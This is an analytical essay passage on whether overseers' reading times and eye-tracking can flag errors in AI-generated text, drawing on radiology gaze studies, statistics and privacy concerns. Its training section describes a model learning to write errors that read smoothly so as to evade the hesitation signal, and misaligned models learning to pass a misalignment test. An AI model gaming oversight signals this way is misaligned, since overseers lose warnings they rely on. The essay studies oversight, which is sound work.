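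An organisation could reduce the overlap by having several people read each passage and averaging their times. If the readers' times vary independently, averaging over n readers divides the standard deviation by √n. With 16 readers, it falls from 10 seconds to 2.5, and d rises from 0.5 to 2.0. The rule would then catch 88% of the flawed passages, and about 19% of its flags would be correct. Even if it caught all 50 flawed passages, only about 21% of its flags would be correct, because it would still flag 190 sound ones.

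But readers' times don't vary independently, because some passages are long or difficult and slow everyone down. Let r be the share of the variance that belongs to the passage itself. Averaging shrinks only the rest, so the slowdown becomes

d / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is 0.5, 16 readers raise d only from 0.5 to 0.69, and about 10% of the flags are correct. Even an unlimited number of readers would raise d only to 0.71.

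Correcting the reading times for each passage's length and difficulty reduces r, because it removes variation that all the readers share. In the example, the passage and the reader each contribute 50 to the variance of 100 (10 seconds squared). If the correction removes 80% of the passage's contribution, 10 remains, and r falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. The average over 16 readers then has a standard deviation of √(10 + 50/16), or 3.6 seconds, so the 5-second slowdown gives a d of 1.38.

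| Assumptions | d | Flawed passages caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reader | 0.50 | 37% | 9% |
| 16 readers, r = 0 | 2.00 | 88% | 19% |
| 16 readers, r = 0.5 | 0.69 | 44% | 10% |
| 16 readers, r = 0.5 before correction | 1.38 | 70% | 16% |

The correction could also remove part of the signal. If an error slows readers because it contains an unexpected word, adjusting for surprisal will subtract some of that slowdown.

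Having sixteen people read every passage also takes a lot of time. If each person spent 30 seconds per passage, 1,000 passages would take about 133 hours in total. In that time, one expert could spend eight minutes checking each passage against reliable sources, and would probably find far more errors.

### Radiologists who saw where they had looked

Radiology offers the closest precedent for a warning based on gaze. Radiologists who search chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer, miss many that are visible. In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody used eye tracking to find out why. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that about 30% of the misses were search errors, in which the eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, the eyes rested on it only briefly. In the remaining 45%, the clinicians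 looked at the nodule for a long time, or repeatedly, and still didn't report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the line between brief and long looks at 600 ms.

Later measurements by the same group were even more encouraging. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) reports that radiologists' gaze dwelt for an average of 2.76 seconds on tumours they reported, 2.44 seconds on regions with a tumour they missed, and 0.51 seconds on tumour-free regions they correctly passed over. Missed tumours therefore received almost as much attention as reported ones, which is the pattern an overseer's tool would need.

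Other researchers have found much shorter looks at missed nodules. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of nodule detection. In one part of this research, dwell time averaged 1.75 seconds on reported nodules and 0.31 seconds on missed ones. A rule that flagged long looks would have found few of those misses.

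Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested such a warning in 1990. After radiologists searched an image, a computer circled every area they had looked at for more than a second, and the radiologists looked again. With the circles, they reported 20% more of the tumours and made 27% fewer false reports than on a second look without circles. The group's combined measure of detection performance rose by 16%. Since they found more tumours but made fewer false reports, the radiologists hadn't simply become readier to report something.

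However, the circles may have mattered more than the gaze data. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers ignored eye movements and circled places that were likely to contain a tumour, and performance rose by 21%. The researchers knew where the tumours were, which a hospital doesn't, so gaze could still be useful for choosing where to put the circles. But the result suggests that gaze helps only in this way, so any other method that chose equally good places would work as well.

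Later trials were less successful. Donovan, Manning and Crawford, in *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, tested 40 people, from complete beginners to experienced radiologists. Half saw their own fixations on each X-ray before looking again, and the others just had a second look. Detection improved by 3.3% on average with the feedback. Most of that came from first-level radiography students, who improved by 8.4%. Similar students improved by 5.3% after a second look alone, although this gain was not statistically significant. The experienced group didn't benefit. In an earlier study of wrist fractures by some of the same researchers, experts did worse after seeing where they had looked.

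In *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024), 78 medical students practiced with displays of where they had searched, displays of where they had looked for at least a second, or no display. The displays brought no benefit on a later test, which students took without them. The test therefore measured what they had learned, not whether a warning helps while someone is working. Kok and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments. Displays of long looks had improved performance in several of them, but displays of searched areas often hadn't.

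*Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent AI system that compares a radiologist's report with the X-ray and uses the gaze recording to point to the region of any finding the report lacks. It identified 71 of 93 missing findings and made only 9 false referrals. But the researchers had created the omissions by altering existing reports, so the gaze came from radiologists who had originally reported the findings. Gaze may look different when a radiologist has really missed one.

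### Why a page differs from an X-ray

A tumour, however faint, has a visible shape that can draw a radiologist's trained eye, even if the radiologist then dismisses it. But a false date looks just like a true one, so the fact that radiologists look for a long time at tumours they miss is not evidence that readers linger on false statements they accept.

A long look also stands out more on an X-ray than in a text, because radiologists can ignore most of the image. Wu and Wolfe cite a study of lung scans in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that area contained 75% of the nodules. A careful reader has to look at nearly every line of a text, and each line takes time whether or not it is correct.

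Reading text may be most like reading an X-ray when a reader briefly doubts a statement and then accepts it. A recording could show readers where they hesitated, since people remember little about their own eye movements. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. The participants did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

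### Marking passages for a second look

The most obvious use of reading time is to send slowly read passages back for another check. *EyeLiveMetrics* (2026) describes a browser plug-in that matches gaze to words and calculates first-pass and rereading times. Its developers checked these measures against commercial software by replaying a recording of one person reading a paragraph in 48-pixel type, about three times the default size on a web page.

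In the single-reader example, someone would have to recheck 208 flagged passages to reach 18 errors. Rechecking 208 passages at random would reach about 10, so the flags would help catch about 8 more, provided the person rechecking recognized every error. That could be worthwhile for a medical leaflet if the second reader knew more than the first or could consult sources. The first reader would probably accept many of the same errors again.

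Flags could also make overseers less careful about everything else. In the experiments by Krupinski and colleagues, radiology residents were worse at detecting tumours just outside a circle than inside it. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) describes a similar problem with software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, because the marks draw attention away from targets elsewhere. In the example, 32 of the 50 errors are in unflagged passages. If the overseer would have caught 10 of those on a careful final read, but skipped it because of the flags, she would catch fewer errors overall than she would have without them.

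### Marking approvals that came too fast

A tool could instead look for passages that nobody seems to have read, which requires no assumption about how people react to errors. Cekini and colleagues predicted a pace of about 230 ms per word for news articles. A 500-word answer takes nearly two minutes to read at that pace. An overseer who approves it after 20 seconds can't have read all of it at or near that pace, and an ordinary interface log is enough to show this.

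Treating a short reading time as a warning fits the results of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers spent less time on the tasks where they left a silent defect in place. This may be partly because they spent no time repairing it. But a fast approval suggests a poor check rather than an error, so it is a reason to have someone read the passage, not to reject it.

Some fast approvals are also justified. An expert may recognise a standard paragraph immediately, or know that only one figure in it could be wrong. Wu and Wolfe argue that looking at less of an X-ray is a sign of growing expertise, and that it would be foolish to make radiologists look at every part before moving on. A minimum time for each passage would likewise slow experts down unnecessarily, and overseers could meet it by leaving the window open without reading.

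An overseer can also approve text slowly without paying attention to it. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* links mind wandering during reading to fewer and longer fixations and more blinking. Someone whose mind drifts may therefore spend longer on a passage than someone who is checking it. Mind wandering is difficult to detect from gaze, and *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* notes that earlier research had not clearly identified reliable markers.

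Telling people what they have overlooked may not help much either. Drew and Williams ran six experiments with 109 people who searched for a faint target in an image. Feedback about where they had or hadn't looked improved accuracy in only one experiment, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated that experiment with more frequent targets. A reminder about unread text might be more useful, because people can rule out some areas of an image from the corner of their eye but can't check a paragraph that way.

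### Training a model on the signal

Developers could also use reading time to train the model that writes the text. GazeReward used predicted gaze to help a reward model match people's preferences. More directly, developers could lower the writing model's reward whenever readers hesitate over its text, hoping it learns to make fewer errors.

The model could learn to write errors that read smoothly. Suppose it writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and marked its fiftieth anniversary in 1975. Some readers will notice the contradiction and look back. The model could prevent this by changing 1975 to 1982, but it could also leave out the opening date. Readers would then have no contradiction to notice, and the anniversary would still be wrong. Training would reward both changes equally. If the model mostly learned the second, its text would contain as many errors as before, and overseers would have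 lost a warning.

One reply is to use the signal only to evaluate finished models, not to train them. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this matters, using the example of a test for misalignment (when an AI system has goals its developers didn't intend). In the example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a model can easily learn to get around it.

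Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 models are aligned. If the developer trains each model to pass the test, the misaligned ones will probably learn to pass too, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead tests only finished models and discards those that fail, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, which raises the chance that a passing model is aligned to 50%.

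According to the post, this strategy achieves little when the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Reading time would be a weak test because, in the single-reader example, 63% of flawed passages go unflagged, compared with 80% of sound ones.

An overseer evaluating a whole model could average reading times over many passages, but the differences between models would be tiny. Suppose 5% of one model's passages are flawed and 10% of another's, and each flawed passage takes 5 seconds longer to read. The second model's passages would then take only 0.25 seconds longer on average, less than 1%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 25,000 readings of each model's text. The models' styles could easily affect reading time more, since Cekini and colleagues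 predicted a difference of about 1.5% in reading time per word between AI rewrites and human originals.

The signal may not be independent of training, because developers already train chatbots on people's preferences, and people who prefer clear, fluent answers will reward text that reads smoothly. A comment on the post makes the general point that a model's training objective may already overlap with the test its developer holds back. A response, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some imperfect measures are more useful in training and others as held-back tests. Training on rereading could be useful if the aim is clear writing, but the developer would then need another way to test for errors.

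### Recording readers at work

Webcams are the cheapest way to record gaze at work, but they are too inaccurate for ordinary text. In *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025), a line in the document reader was 3.3 mm high on one laptop and 4.1 mm on another. From 60 cm away, WebGazer's average error of 4.17 degrees is about 44 mm, or 11 to 13 lines. The newer method for stored video, with an error of 2.4 degrees, could be off by 6 to 8 lines. Even the study's dedicated tracker, accurate to 0.3 degrees under the best conditions, could be off by 3 mm, nearly the height of a line.

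Larger type helps but makes the text impractical to read. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that WebGazer could locate gaze to within 1.4 letters only if a large screen showed about 18 characters per line. *Leveraging Human Reading Behavior for Keyphrase Extraction* (2026) came close to this layout in a webcam experiment, using 50-pixel type with at most 19 characters per line and two lines on the screen. A 500-word answer would fill more than 80 such screens.

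Webcam recordings can also lag. Serrano-Carot and colleagues describe experiments on spoken language in which effects appeared 300 to 800 ms later with WebGazer than in the laboratory. A similar delay in reading could make a reaction appear one to three words after the word that caused it. The researchers also cite a study in which webcam gaze predicted comprehension errors and mind wandering, so webcams may be more useful for judging how well someone is reading than for finding the incorrect sentence.

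Even dedicated eye trackers can produce poor data. Kok and colleagues used one, but data from only 34 of the 52 students who received gaze displays met their strict quality standard. The word-detection study recalibrated its trackers every day and after every break because a change in posture greatly affected accuracy. Overseers would face similar interruptions.

People may also read differently when they know they are being recorded. Donovan and colleagues caution against generalising from an eye-tracking laboratory to ordinary practice. Expectations can also change how long people look. Van De Luecht and Reed report that readers of X-rays took 2.32 seconds longer over decisions when they expected more abnormalities, without becoming more accurate. An overseer who knows that quick approvals attract attention might stay on each passage longer without checking it any better. The recorded times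 would then look reassuring but be weaker evidence of careful checking.

Privacy also limits the choice of method. Serrano-Carot and colleagues point out that people can be identified from videos of their faces, so researchers need specific consent to store the recordings. Processing the video in the reader's own browser avoids storing it but limits the available computing power. The more accurate method works on stored recordings, so an employer would have to choose between accuracy and privacy.

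Even without the video, gaze data can reveal things like how well an employee knows a subject or how often their mind wanders. An employer could use this to rate staff, who would then have a reason to read in whatever way earns a good rating. Keeping the detailed recording on the overseer's own computer and sharing only a list of passages to recheck would reduce that risk. Logging how long each passage stays on screen would not require a camera, though staff might still object to being timed.
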